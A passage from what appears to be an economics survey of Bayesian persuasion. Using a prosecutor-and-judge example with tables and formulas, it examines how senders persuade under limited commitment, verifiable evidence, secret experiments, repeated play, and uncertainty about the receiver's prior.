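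Kamenica and Gentzkow point to registration as a way to bind senders in medical research. Major biomedical journals consider a randomised trial only if its organisers registered it before enrolling anyone, and drug companies submit their trial designs to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance. These rules do more to fix the design than to ensure that results are reported. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, cite a study of 4,209 trials that were due to submit results to the FDA in 2018 and 2019, of which only 40.9 percent met the one-year deadline. They also recall that Merck delayed releasing data from post-approval trials linking its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. They add that outright falsification is less common and usually carries harsher penalties. Their evidence therefore gives much more support to the assumption that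 senders do not fabricate results than to the assumption that senders disclose all of them.

Finally, the receiver may watch the test herself, as when a soft drink maker runs a public taste test or a software company offers a limited trial version. This is the most secure of the five cases because she doesn't have to trust anyone else. It also gives the sender fewer signals to choose from. A software company can decide which features to include in the trial, but it would struggle to design one that misleads exactly 3/7 of the customers the product does not suit.

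Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that parts of the commitment assumption matter less than they seem to. A sender using an optimal signal never wants to gather and report more information afterwards. In the courtroom example, the judge is either already willing to convict or certain of innocence, in which case no further test can change her mind. It also doesn't matter if the prosecutor can withhold the result, as long as anything he reports is verifiable and the judge knows which investigation he ran. Both arguments fail if he can run a second investigation without her knowledge.

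Researchers who cannot defend the commitment assumption use the commitment payoff as an upper bound on what the sender can achieve. However the sender communicates, the receiver's possible beliefs afterwards average to the prior, and she acts on the belief she reaches. A sender with commitment could choose a signal that produces the same beliefs and actions, so he can do at least as well. The argument covers cheap talk, verifiable disclosure and messages that are costly to falsify.

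The bound is not very informative if the sender's actual payoff is far below it, and in the prosecutor's case cheap talk gains the sender nothing. Kamenica and Lin calculate that, as the number of states grows, the share of possible preferences for which commitment adds nothing to cheap talk approaches 1/nⁿ, where n is the number of actions. That is a quarter with two actions and one in 27 with three. Real conflicts of interest are not drawn at random from all possible preferences, but the result gives no reason to expect that senders can usually reach the bound without commitment.

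### A rule that binds only some of the time

A forensic laboratory may follow its protocol in most cases and give in to the prosecutor in the rest. Suppose the announced rule binds with probability r, and otherwise the prosecutor chooses the report himself. The judge knows r but can't tell whether a given report followed the rule. When the rule doesn't bind, the prosecutor always reports "guilty" if that report leads to conviction.

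Let the announced rule report every guilty defendant as guilty, along with a share q of the innocent. An innocent defendant then gets a "guilty" report with probability rq + (1 − r). The judge convicts if

0.3 ≥ 0.7 × (rq + 1 − r), or q ≤ 1 − 4/(7r)

Suppose the announced rule binds the prosecutor with probability r = 0.8. The share q of innocent defendants that the rule reports as "guilty" can then be at most 2/7, instead of the 3/7 allowed when the rule always binds. Of 1,000 cases, the rule binds in 800, and it produces "guilty" reports for all 240 guilty defendants and 160 of the 560 innocent ones. In the other 200 cases, the prosecutor reports all 60 guilty and all 140 innocent defendants as "guilty". The lower q offsets these 140 false reports, so there are still 600 "guilty" reports, half of them correct, and the judge convicts on all of them.

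| Probability that the rule binds | Largest share of innocent defendants the rule can report as guilty | Conviction rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 37% | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 29% | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 18% | 0.6 |
| 4/7 | 0% | 0.6 |
| Below 4/7 | No rule persuades the judge | 0 |

At r = 4/7, the official report must be perfectly accurate. Below that, even a perfect official report cannot offset the unbound ones, and the conviction rate drops abruptly from 0.6 to zero. This makes it risky for the prosecutor to misjudge his own credibility. If he thinks r is 0.8, he promises q = 2/7, but if the judge thinks r is 0.75, her posterior after "guilty" is 0.48 and she acquits everyone. He would have been safer promising a more accurate report than he thought necessary.

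The 4/7 figure also depends on the judge convicting whenever guilt is at least 50 percent likely. If she required a 90 percent probability of guilt, the commitment payoff would be 0.33, and r would have to be at least 0.95 for the prosecutor to get it. If she required certainty, she would convict nobody unless r were exactly 1.

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, solve this problem for any finite numbers of states and actions, provided that the sender cares only about the receiver's action. They divide messages into those that give the sender his highest payoff and the rest. An unbound sender uses only the first group. Let k be the total probability of the rest, and let γ and β be the receiver's average beliefs after messages in the first group and in the rest. The sender's best payoff is the largest value of

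k × C(β) + (1 − k) × Q(γ)

subject to two conditions:

- kβ + (1 − k)γ equals the prior, as Bayes plausibility requires.
- In every state θ, (1 − k)γ(θ) is at least (1 − r) times the prior probability of θ, because all the unbound reports belong to the first group.

Q is the quasiconcave envelope, which gives the sender's best cheap-talk payoff. C is the concave envelope of the sender's payoff graph after the graph is capped at height Q(γ). The cap is needed because an unbound sender would switch to any message with a higher payoff. In the prosecutor's case, γ is 0.5, β is 0 and k is 0.4. The second condition, applied to innocence, then becomes 0.3 ≥ 0.7(1 − r), as before.

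Lower credibility doesn't change the judge's payoff, which is 0.7 with or without persuasion. With more than two actions, the receiver can gain from lower credibility. In Lipnowski and colleagues' main example, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible and commissions a report from the central bank. The economy is good or bad with equal probability. The firm invests 2 if it thinks the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, nothing if it is below 1/4, and 1 in between. With full commitment, the leader chooses a report that moves the firm's belief to either 1/4 or 3/4. Average investment is then 1.5, and the firm's average profit is 1/4, the same as with no report. If credibility r is 2/3, the leader's possible interference makes this report too vague to raise the firm's belief to 3/4, so his best choice is a fully revealing report. Average investment drops to 4/3,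 while the firm's profit rises to 1/3. If r is any lower, the leader gives up on persuasion and investment falls to 1.

They then prove three general results. First, apart from some knife-edge preferences, whenever a fully credible sender would find it useful to hide part of the bad news, the receiver gains from a less credible sender at some prior and some level of credibility. Second, sudden collapses like the prosecutor's happen at some prior and some r unless the sender and receiver have no conflict, meaning that the sender gets his highest possible payoff from revealing any state. Third, a small drop in credibility from r = 1 does not make the commitment payoff collapse if the receiver is willing to take the sender's favourite action without ruling out any state, which holds for almost all preferences. Researchers can therefore assume full commitment when it fails only slightly, though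 in the example of the judge who requires 90 percent, the failure has to be very small.

*Bayesian persuasion under partial commitment* (Min, 2021) studies a model where the sender's payoff may also depend on the state, and finds that the sender never loses from a higher probability that his commitment binds. In a standard case, all states in a range are equally likely and each player's loss is the squared distance between the action and that player's ideal point. However far apart their interests are, both players can then do strictly better under partial commitment than under cheap talk, and better still under full commitment. The contrast with the central bank comes from the payoffs. In Min's case, if the two ideal points differ by a constant, a committed sender wants full disclosure, because any vagueness makes the action less accurate for him too. Commitment then helps the receiver,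 whereas the head of state uses it to withhold information from the firm.

The calculation also assumes that the judge knows r and the announced rule. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*, study a receiver who doesn't know the rule but first sees a sample of past messages together with the true states, certified by a trusted third party. If half of the "guilty" reports in a large sample were correct, the judge can infer that a new "guilty" report has about a one-half chance of being correct, without working out which reports were unbound. Their guarantee requires that she strictly prefer to follow the recommendations, so the prosecutor must promise slightly fewer false reports than the optimum allows. It also requires a sample that he could not tamper with, and it is hard to see who could certify whether past defendants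 were guilty, as someone could certify past weather.

### Checking only how often each message appears

Universities publish grade distributions, and anyone can count how many bonds an agency has rated AAA. Lin and Liu study how far such counts can substitute for commitment. In their model, the sender can depart from his announced rule in any way that leaves the overall frequency of each message unchanged. A rule is credible if no such departure makes him better off, given how the receiver responds to each message.

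Every rule is credible for the prosecutor. If the judge can see that 60 percent of his reports are "guilty", he can change which defendants get that report but not how many. She still convicts 600 of every 1,000, and he doesn't care which ones. More generally, Lin and Liu prove that all rules are credible when the sender's payoff does not depend on the state, so the sender keeps the full commitment payoff.

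This result depends on the prosecutor being indifferent between honesty and cheating, since he would earn the same by labelling 600 defendants "guilty" at random. If a proper investigation took any effort, he would prefer random labelling. Lin and Liu's other examples show how much a small preference can matter.

A used-car seller has 300 good cars and 700 bad ones, and buyers will buy a car if it is good with probability at least 0.5. He earns 2 from any sale, while an unsold good car is worth 1 to him and an unsold bad one is worth nothing. If he could commit to a rule for passing cars, he would pass all the good cars and 300 of the bad ones, and earn 1,200. But if buyers can check only that he passes 600 cars, he can fail the good cars and pass 600 bad ones. He would still sell 600 cars and would keep the 300 good ones, so he would earn 1,500. Buyers foresee this, so he can't sell any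 cars under a credible rule.

A school with the same proportions of strong and weak students faces no such temptation if it earns 2 from placing a strong student and 1 from placing a weak one. It would lose money by swapping the two, so its optimal rule is credible. A prosecutor who even slightly preferred convicting the guilty would also have a strict incentive to be honest.

The general test extends these swaps to longer chains. Take any list of state-action pairs (θ₁, a₁), …, (θₙ, aₙ) that occur under the rule, and let v be the sender's payoff. The rule is credible if and only if, for every such list,

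v(a₁, θ₁) + … + v(aₙ, θₙ) ≥ v(a₂, θ₁) + … + v(a₁, θₙ)

The right-hand side is the sender's payoff if each action were moved to the previous state in the list. Lin and Liu show that the sender can't credibly convey any useful information when a higher state makes a higher action more attractive to the receiver but strictly less attractive to the sender. They apply this to a market where the price of a car adjusts to what buyers believe. The seller would reveal quality perfectly if he could commit, but can credibly reveal nothing useful if buyers see only how often he sends each message. Published statistics can thus replace commitment completely or not at all, depending on which states the sender would most like to misreport.

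### Evidence that the sender cannot fake

Section one's comparison gave the prosecutor a conviction rate of 0.3 under verifiable disclosure, half the commitment payoff. Titova and Zhang show that this gap comes partly from having only two states. Their sender knows the state and can make any true statement about it, however vague. He prefers higher actions whatever the state, and the receiver chooses from finitely many actions. They prove that he can get the commitment payoff in equilibrium if and only if some optimal outcome under commitment has two properties:

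- It is deterministic, so that each state always leads to the same action.
- It is incentive-compatible, so that in each state the sender gets at least what he would get by revealing it.

The prosecutor's optimum has the second property but lacks the first, because the judge convicts an innocent defendant with probability 3/7 even though all innocent defendants are identical in the model. Suppose instead that innocent defendants differ in ways the evidence can show, and that 300 of the 700 were near the scene, as were all 300 guilty defendants. The prosecutor can truthfully show that a defendant was near the scene whenever this is so. Half of these 600 defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts all 600 without the prosecutor using a random test or having a promise to keep.

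With two actions and a continuous range of states, Titova and Zhang find that an optimal outcome with both properties always exists, so verifiable evidence can fully replace commitment. Even with two states, evidence can replace commitment if chance determines which evidence is available, for example if 3/7 of innocent defendants leave the same traces as the guilty. But the sender can't guarantee this outcome. There is always another equilibrium in which he reveals everything, because the receiver interprets any vague statement in the way that is worst for the sender. A sender with commitment can avoid that equilibrium by choosing his signal.

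### Secret experiments and selective disclosure

In Titova and Zhang's model, the sender knows the state from the start, but a drug company has to run trials to learn whether its drug works, and it may run more of them than anyone else knows. Arieli and Stewart, and separately Dai and colleagues, modelled a sender who can run experiments in private and disclose only the results he likes. He cannot fake a result, and the receiver doesn't know how many experiments he was able to run. The two groups' answers look contradictory.

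Arieli and Stewart find that the sender can still get the full commitment payoff. The prosecutor, for instance, might be able to run either one test or two, with equal probability. He uses a test that is positive for every guilty defendant and for a share f of the innocent, runs it as often as he can, and shows the judge one positive result if he has any. An innocent defendant then yields a positive result to show with probability

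0.5f + 0.5 × (1 − (1 − f)²)

This equals 3/7 when f is about 0.32. If the judge took a positive result on this test at face value, she would put the probability of guilt at 0.57. She puts it at 0.5 because she knows the prosecutor may have tried twice. The more accurate test offsets her discount, so she still convicts 60 percent of defendants.

Their theorem requires that the sender can always run at least one experiment, that the optimal outcome under commitment is unique, and that the receiver has a "punishing" action. This is an action, or a random choice between actions, that is optimal for her under some belief and that the sender never prefers, in any state, to an action used in the optimum. The receiver takes it if the sender discloses anything unexpected. Such an action always exists when the sender's payoff does not depend on the state, but when it does, the result can fail. In one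 of their examples, a sender slightly prefers rejection when he knows the state is good. If he can run two experiments, he uses one to learn the state and then does not disclose good news, which undermines an optimum in which the receiver always accepts in the good state.

The first requirement matters for the prosecutor. Arieli and Stewart show that when the sender's payoff does not depend on the state, he can face some chance of having no experiment without losing anything, provided that chance stays below or at a limit. The limit is the probability that the optimal experiment leads to his least favourite action, taken in the state where that probability is lowest. For the prosecutor the limit is zero, because the judge never acquits a guilty defendant under the optimal experiment, so any chance of having no test lowers his conviction rate. If he has no test in one case out of ten and otherwise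 proceeds as above, the rate is 0.54.

Dai and colleagues give the sender more help by letting him first commit to a public experiment whose result everyone sees. The additional experiments are private. His payoff depends only on the receiver's action, and he again has a unique optimal signal. Even so, they find that he can lose part of the commitment payoff in every equilibrium.

In a courtroom version of their three-action example, the judge can acquit, convict on a lesser charge or convict on the full charge, and these are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the prosecutor. She convicts on the lesser charge once the probability of guilt reaches 1/3 and on the full charge once it reaches 2/3. With the usual prior of 0.3, his best signal reports "guilty" for all 300 guilty defendants and 600 innocent ones. The judge convicts all 900 on the lesser charge, and his average payoff is 1.8. But a prosecutor with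 a conclusive follow-up test would run it in secret, present the proof if the defendant turned out to be guilty, and otherwise say nothing. If the judge thinks he may have had such a test, her belief in guilt falls below 1/3 when she sees no proof, and she acquits. This also hurts a prosecutor who had no further test, because he cannot prove that he had none.

If the receiver knew how many extra tests the sender could run, he could prove that he was hiding nothing by running that many uninformative tests and showing her all the results. Dai and colleagues show that in this case he gets the commitment payoff in every equilibrium.

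When she does not know, the answer depends on the beliefs that the optimal signal produces. They call a belief credible if the sender could not gain by revealing any of the states it leaves possible. The belief of 1/3 is not credible, because revealing guilt would raise his payoff from 2 to 3. Suppose that states and actions can be ranked so that the sender always prefers higher actions and higher states make higher actions more attractive to the receiver. Then:

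- If every belief produced by the optimal signal is credible, some equilibrium gives the sender the commitment payoff, whatever the receiver thinks about his capacity for extra experiments.
- If at least one belief is not credible, there is a range of opinions about his capacity for which every equilibrium leaves him short by at least some fixed amount.

Another theorem drops the ranking but assumes there is a state in which the sender strictly prefers revealing the state to leaving the receiver with any belief the optimal signal produces there. The sender then gets less than the commitment payoff whenever enough different capacities each have a non-negligible probability. But if the receiver is nearly sure of the sender's capacity, the sender can get close to that payoff.

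The groups agree on the original two-verdict case. Both of the judge's posteriors, 0 and 0.5, are credible because revealing guilt cannot give the prosecutor more than the conviction he already gets. The groups disagree about the case with a lesser charge, where he still gets 1.8 under Arieli and Stewart's theorem. Arieli and Stewart's equilibrium concept allows the receiver to hold any belief after an unexpected disclosure. The judge could therefore acquit even if the prosecutor produced unexpected but conclusive proof of guilt, and this threat keeps him from looking for such proof. Dai and colleagues require the judge to rule out whatever the evidence rules out, so she has to convict.

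In a revision of November 2026, Arieli and Stewart add this requirement. The sender can then still get the commitment payoff if a suitable punishment exists for every set of states that the evidence might leave open. When the sender's payoff does not depend on the state, this condition is equivalent to Dai and colleagues' requirement that all the beliefs be credible. Which beliefs are reasonable after a surprise remains in dispute. Arieli and Stewart point out that the stricter requirement has no effect if every experiment leaves at least a small probability on each state. But a judge who acquits on nearly conclusive proof of guilt is hardly more believable than one who acquits on conclusive proof, so the stricter requirement seems the better guide for courts and drug regulators.

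### Repeated play and reputation

A sender who expects to face many receivers has a reason to keep his word if they can learn whether he did. In Best and Quigley's model, as Zhang and Li describe it, a long-lived sender's messages affect a public record of his accuracy, which affects how far later receivers believe him. Lin and Liu note that the feedback about past states is coarse. Coarse feedback suits the prosecutor's problem because a single wrongful conviction is consistent with his rule, but a long run in which three quarters of his "guilty" reports were wrong is not. Other models rely on the receiver's uncertainty about the sender's type. The sender may always follow his announced rule, as in work by Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, or have a private cost of lying, as in work by Pei. According to Arieli and Stewart's summary of the results on reputation, the sender can get the commitment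 payoff, at least approximately, under some conditions.

These models require someone to learn the truth eventually, but a court may never find out whether a convicted defendant was guilty. Jain (2026), in *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback*, asks what repetition can achieve without this feedback. The sender sees a new state each period and sends a message. Neither player observes payoffs, and the sender doesn't see what the receiver does, like a financial adviser who never learns whether the client took the advice. The receiver can still count messages. She divides time into long blocks and gives each message a quota, say 60 "guilty" reports per 100 cases. Once the sender has used up the quota for one message, the receiver treats any further use of it as a different message whose quota is still open.

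The quotas reproduce Lin and Liu's restriction, since the sender can change which states he reports as guilty but not how often he says "guilty". Jain proves that repeated play can achieve every equilibrium payoff of the one-period model with that restriction. A sender whose payoff does not depend on the state therefore gets the full commitment payoff. The proof assumes that the probability of moving to a different state depends only on the state being entered, not on the one being left. This holds for independent cases and for any process with two states.

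Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos studied nearly the same situation with independent states and found that repetition gives such a sender no more than ordinary cheap talk does. Jain traces the difference to the definition of equilibrium. Near the end of a block, the quotas may force the receiver to choose an action that does not fit her beliefs. Kuvalekar and colleagues rule this out by requiring her to act optimally after every history. Jain uses uniform equilibrium, which requires only that very patient players cannot gain more than a tiny amount on average by deviating. This allows the receiver to take such actions because they make up only a small fraction of a long block. Counting messages can therefore replace commitment only if the receiver will follow the quotas in the few cases where she would prefer another action.

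## When the sender does not know what the receiver believes or will learn

A prosecutor who keeps to his announced signal can still win no convictions if he misjudges what the judge believes. Suppose he thinks her prior is 0.3, like his, but it is really 0.25. He reports every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones as "guilty". After such a report her posterior is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75 × 3/7) = 0.4375, below the 0.5 she needs to convict, so she acquits everyone. She would also acquit everyone if her prior were 0.299, because her posterior would reach only 0.499.

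The prosecutor loses far less from a mistake in the other direction. If the judge's prior probability of guilt is 0.35, the judge convicts after every "guilty" report, and the conviction rate is still 0.6. The prosecutor could have raised it to 0.68 by reporting more innocent defendants as guilty.

The prosecutor can protect himself by designing the signal for a more sceptical judge than he expects. A judge with prior p convicts after a "guilty" report if the share of innocent defendants who get that report is at most p/(1 − p). The conviction rates below use the prosecutor's own prior of 0.3.

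| Lowest prior he guards against | Largest share of innocent defendants reported as guilty | Conviction rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 43% | 0.600 |
| 0.25 | 33% | 0.533 |
| 0.20 | 25% | 0.475 |
| 0.10 | 11% | 0.378 |
| Just above 0 | Almost none | 0.300 |

The prosecutor loses a ninth of his convictions if he guards against the possibility that the judge's prior is 0.25, but he could lose all of them if he doesn't. How cautious he should be depends on what he knows about the judge and what else she might learn.

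### Open disagreement

The prosecutor needs no protection if he knows exactly how sceptical the judge is. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study a sender and a receiver who have different priors and know each other's. Neither rules out any state, and they agree on how the signal works. Each player's posterior then determines the other's, whatever the signal. To get the receiver's posterior, multiply the sender's posterior for each state by

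receiver's prior of that state ÷ sender's prior of that state

and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

In the example, the prosecutor's odds of guilt start at 3 to 7 and the judge's at 1 to 3, so her odds are always 7/9 of his. She convicts when her odds reach 1 to 1, at which point his are 9 to 7, a probability of 0.5625. He can therefore treat her as a judge who shares his prior but convicts only at a probability of 0.5625 or higher. Concavification then gives him a conviction probability of 0.3 ÷ 0.5625 = 0.533, as in the table.

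Disagreement can also create opportunities for the sender. Alonso and Câmara describe a politician who wants a bureaucrat to put effort into a new project. Its benefit to her agency is 1, 1.5 or 2, and her effort equals the benefit she expects. He assigns the three values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, while she assigns them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. She therefore expects a benefit of 1.7 and he expects only 1.1, so he seems to have good reason not to inform her. He would expect a pilot study that revealed the benefit to lower her average effort to 1.1.

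But he gains from a study that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, her effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, she considers 2 five times as likely as 1, and her effort rises to 1.83. She gives the second result a probability of 0.6, so on average she expects no change in her effort. He gives it a probability of 0.9, because he is fairly sure that the benefit is 1, so he expects her effort to average 1.8.

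If the politician and the bureaucrat had a common prior, no study could raise the bureaucrat's average effort. Alonso and Câmara prove that with different priors the sender can almost always gain if there are at least three states, the receiver's action equals her expectation of the state, and the sender's payoff varies smoothly with that action and is nowhere flat. This holds even if the sender's only aim is to make the receiver worse off. Because effort changes gradually with beliefs, a small mistake about the bureaucrat's prior would do the politician little harm. Such a mistake is riskier for the prosecutor, since a small change in belief can reverse a verdict.

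### An unknown prior

Prosecutors often prepare a case before they know which judge will hear it. Kosterina (2022), in *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, models a sender who knows only a lower bound on the probability that the receiver's prior gives each state. For state w, the bound is (1 − a) × g(w), where g is a reference prior and a is a number between 0 and 1. A higher a means that the sender knows less. If g puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 and a is 1/6, the judge's prior probability of guilt can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.417.

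Under the max-min criterion, the sender finds the lowest payoff each signal could give him across the receiver's possible priors, and chooses the signal for which this payoff is highest. He still uses his own prior to calculate how often each message will occur. With two states, the receiver's lowest possible prior is the worst one for every signal, so the prosecutor uses the signal that the first table gives for a judge whose prior is 0.25.

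With more states, the worst prior for the sender can depend on the signal he chooses. In one of Kosterina's examples, the state is 0, 1 or 2, and the receiver acts if she expects it to be at least 1.6 on average. Her prior probabilities for the three states are either (0, 1/2, 1/2) or (1/2, 0, 1/2). The first prior is worse for the sender if he recommends action in states 1 and 2, and the second is worse if he recommends it in states 0 and 2. He can persuade her under both priors with a single message that he sends always in state 2, with probability 2/3 in state 1 and with probability 1/4 in state 0.

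These probabilities follow a pattern. State 1 is 0.6 below the threshold and state 0 is 1.6 below it, and 2/3 × 0.6 and 1/4 × 1.6 both equal 0.4. Kosterina proves a general version for a continuous range of states. The sender always recommends the action at or above the threshold w*. In a state w below it, he either never recommends it or does so with probability

min{c ÷ (w* − w), 1}

where c is the same for every state. The worst prior puts as much probability as it can on the states where the recommendation misleads the receiver most, so the sender does best by spreading the harm evenly. He includes a state if his own prior for it, divided by g(w) × (w* − w), is above a cutoff. This favours states that he considers likely, that are close to the threshold, and whose probability in the receiver's mind he knows little about. If he knew that she shared his prior, he would recommend the action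 in every state above some point and in none below it.

This result requires a rich enough set of possible priors. In the example, suppose the sender gives states 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each. The single message earns him 11/24, but he could earn 1/2 with two messages. He would send the first always in state 0 and half the time in state 2, and the second always in state 1 and half the time in state 2. Each message persuades the receiver under one of her two priors. If her prior could also be the average of the two, neither message would persuade her under that prior, and the sender's guaranteed payoff from this signal would be zero. Kosterina's set of priors always includes such averages.

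The sender always loses from knowing less. The receiver prefers an ignorant sender to one who knows her prior exactly, but making an ignorant sender more ignorant can hurt her. Kosterina suggests that courts might therefore limit what prosecutors learn about the judge assigned to their case. This could hurt defendants, though. In this model, a prosecutor who shares the judge's prior and knows it never gets a completely innocent defendant convicted, whereas one who spreads his recommendations over many states sometimes does.

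### Private information

A judge may share the prosecutor's prior but learn something on her own, perhaps from a newspaper, before she sees his evidence. In *Robust Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Hu and Weng 2018), the sender doesn't know what source the receiver has used. He knows only that her resulting belief lies in a certain range and that her possible beliefs average to the common prior. He again uses the max-min criterion, this time over every source that fits the range.

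Suppose the judge's private belief lies between 0.25 and 0.35. It might almost always be 0.299 and occasionally 0.35, in which case the prosecutor would hardly ever win a conviction with his usual signal. Hu and Weng derive a formula for the best response when there are two states. For this range, the prosecutor should use the signal designed for a judge at 0.25 as long as the common prior is below about 0.339. At a prior of 0.3, he again wins a conviction with probability 0.533.

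If the common prior is above 0.339, private beliefs near 0.25 must be rare, because otherwise the average belief would be below the prior. The prosecutor then gains by not persuading the judge when the judge's private belief is lowest, because this allows more convictions when it is higher. A prosecutor who does not know the judge's prior cannot make this trade, because low priors may not be rare.

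Hu and Weng also prove two results for any finite number of states. As the range shrinks towards the common prior, the sender's guaranteed payoff approaches the commitment payoff, provided that every action the receiver might take is her only best choice at some belief. A signal close to the usual optimal one achieves this, though the optimal signal itself generally does not. If the sender knows nothing about the receiver's source, full disclosure gives him the best guarantee, because she might already know the state and then no signal could influence her. The prosecutor's guarantee in that case is 0.3.

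### Preparing for the most damaging further information

Further information can also arrive after the sender's message, from someone who chooses it in response. Dworczak and Pavan (2022), in *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best*, add a player called Nature who sees the message and can then tell the receiver anything about the state. The sender has a conjecture, for example that nobody else will provide information, but does not fully trust it. He chooses in two steps:

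1. He calculates what each signal would earn if Nature did as much damage as possible, including by breaking ties against him. He keeps only the signals with the highest such payoff.
2. Among these, he picks the signal that earns the most if his conjecture is right.

In the courtroom, Nature could be a defence lawyer who can order any second test. Suppose the prosecutor reports only 10 percent of innocent defendants as guilty. Of 1,000 defendants, 300 guilty and 70 innocent ones get a "guilty" report. Without a second test, the judge would convict all 370. The lawyer orders a test that proves the guilt of 231 of them and finds nothing on the others. The judge can't tell the remaining 69 guilty defendants from the 70 innocent ones, so she acquits them all. The prosecutor gets 231 convictions, compared with 300 under full disclosure. Each innocent defendant he reports as guilty allows the lawyer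 to free roughly one guilty defendant as well.

| Share of innocent defendants reported as guilty | Conviction rate if nobody else provides information | Conviction rate after the most damaging second test |
|---|---|---|
| 3/7 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.533 | 0.067 |
| 1/10 | 0.370 | 0.230 |
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

Step 1 rules out every signal except full disclosure, so the prosecutor has no choice to make in step 2. His payoff is 0.3, half the commitment payoff. The signal that protected him against a prior of 0.25 at little loss of payoff gives him almost no protection against a lawyer who can order any test.

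Dworczak and Pavan give a general condition for when the sender must separate two states, meaning that he never leaves the receiver thinking that both are possible. Let V be his payoff at a given belief of the receiver, with ties broken against him. He must separate states ω and ω′ if, for some λ strictly between 0 and 1,

V(probability λ on ω and 1 − λ on ω′) < λ × V(certainty of ω) + (1 − λ) × V(certainty of ω′)

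The left side is his payoff if the receiver is left with the mixed belief, and the right side is his average payoff if she learns the truth. Whenever the sender leaves both states possible, Nature can produce this mixed belief with some probability and reveal the state otherwise. For the prosecutor, a belief in guilt of 0.1 meets the condition, because he gets 0 at that belief but would get 0.1 on average if the truth were revealed.

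With two states, the criterion either requires full disclosure or imposes no restriction. With more states, the sender can often withhold some information. Dworczak and Pavan consider a court where half of defendants are innocent, a quarter are guilty of a misdemeanour and a quarter of a felony. The judge convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 2/3. She gives a convicted defendant the maximum sentence if a felony is at least as likely as a misdemeanour, and a shorter one otherwise. The prosecutor wants long sentences. If sentences range from 2 to 10 years, his average payoffs are as follows.

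| Signal | Average sentence if the conjecture is right | Average sentence in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Usual optimum, which reports half of the innocent as guilty | 7.5 years | 0 |
| Reveal innocence, but pool the two crimes | 5 years | 3 years |
| Full disclosure | 3 years | 3 years |

Full disclosure and the signal that pools the crimes do equally well in the worst case, so a sender who considered only that case could not choose between them. The two-step criterion selects the pooling signal because it yields two more years in the case that the prosecutor thinks most plausible.

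In some problems the sender loses nothing by being cautious in this way. Suppose a sender gives a monopolist information about buyers in order to help them. Under full disclosure the monopolist charges each buyer what the product is worth to her, so buyers gain nothing. Further information can't make them worse off than that, so the sender's usual optimal signal passes step 1. If he wanted to help the monopolist instead, he would have to disclose everything.

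### Which leaks are worth fearing

Dworczak and Pavan show that a sender can make the same choice without giving the worst case absolute priority. Under fairly mild conditions, he need only maximise a weighted average of his payoffs in the worst case and under his conjecture, with a large enough weight on the worst case. For the prosecutor, who gives up half his convictions to guard against a lawyer who may not exist, that weight must be above one half. With any lower weight, he goes back to reporting 3/7 of innocent defendants as guilty, which guarantees him no convictions. He never chooses an intermediate level of protection.

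The prosecutor can guarantee himself more than the full-disclosure payoff if he assumes limits on what the lawyer can do. In the model of Kitano and Yanagita, the sender associates each signal with a set of more informative signals that might replace it, and judges the signal by his payoff from the worst of these. Suppose the second test can prove the guilt of at most a tenth of guilty defendants and shows nothing else. The guilt of at least 270 of the 300 guilty defendants then remains unproven, so the prosecutor can report just under 270 innocent defendants as guilty. The judge convicts nearly 570 in total, whether or not the lawyer orders the test. If the test can prove the guilt of a share x of guilty defendants, the prosecutor's guaranteed payoff is 0.6 − 0.3x. This falls to the full-disclosure payoff of 0.3 only if the test can expose every guilty defendant.

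Kitano and Yanagita also assume that the receiver learns nothing if the sender stays silent. This matters if the judge is already inclined to convict. With a prior of 0.7 that the defendant is guilty, a silent prosecutor would win every case in their model, while under Dworczak and Pavan's criterion he would disclose everything and win only 70 percent of cases. The assumption suits a receiver who only checks what the sender tells her, but not a judge who will hear from the defence in any case.

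They derive the model from axioms about how a sender ranks combinations of a signal and a menu of actions for the receiver. Under the most distinctive axiom, the leaks the sender fears do not depend on the menu. This is questionable, since a judge who can impose a long sentence has more reason to seek a second opinion than one who can only impose a fine. The axioms also don't determine which leaks the sender should fear, which depends on who else can investigate and what tests they can run. Fearing every possible leak seems sensible in a court with an active and well-funded defence, but excessive for a school whose students' future employers may learn a little from extracurricular activities, one of Hu and Weng's examples.

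### Inferring the prior from past decisions

The main example in *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal 2025) is a prosecutor new to a court who doesn't know what share of defendants are guilty but can look up how often judges convict. The judges know the share, and they convict 40 percent of defendants. The prosecutor also knows that they convict when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. If earlier prosecutors all maximised convictions, half of the convicted defendants were guilty and none of the acquitted ones were, so 20 percent of all defendants are guilty. If they all minimised convictions, everyone convicted was guilty and so were half of those acquitted, so the share is 70 percent. Any share in between is also possible.

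Under the max-min criterion, the prosecutor designs his investigation as if 20 percent of defendants were guilty, and reports a quarter of innocent defendants as guilty. This guarantees him a conviction rate of 0.4, and if 30 percent of defendants are guilty, he gets 0.475. By the same reasoning, he can match any past conviction rate. He therefore needs very little data, but he can't be sure to do better than his predecessors.

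Rosenthal proves that even this guarantee fails when there are two actions and more than two states, so no signal is certain to do as well as the unknown signals that produced the data. Many different priors may be just pessimistic enough to fit the data, and a signal that is best for one is not best for the others. The sender can recover the guarantee with further data, such as the probability of each state in which the receiver would strictly prefer the action the sender doesn't want.

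### Learning while persuading

A sender who faces many similar cases can adjust his signal as he learns. Researchers measure his progress by regret, which here means his total shortfall over T periods from what he could have earned with full knowledge. If regret grows more slowly than T, his average shortfall per period approaches zero.

Zu's doctoral thesis, *Leveraging Robustness for Information Design in Uncertain Environments*, presents joint work with Krishnamurthy Iyer and Haifeng Xu on a platform that makes recommendations to its users. Neither the platform nor its users know how often each state occurs, but the platform observes the states over time. In each period, it works out which frequencies are consistent with its data and chooses the best signal whose recommendations users would follow under all of those frequencies. As the data accumulate, the range of frequencies shrinks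 and the platform needs a smaller safety margin.

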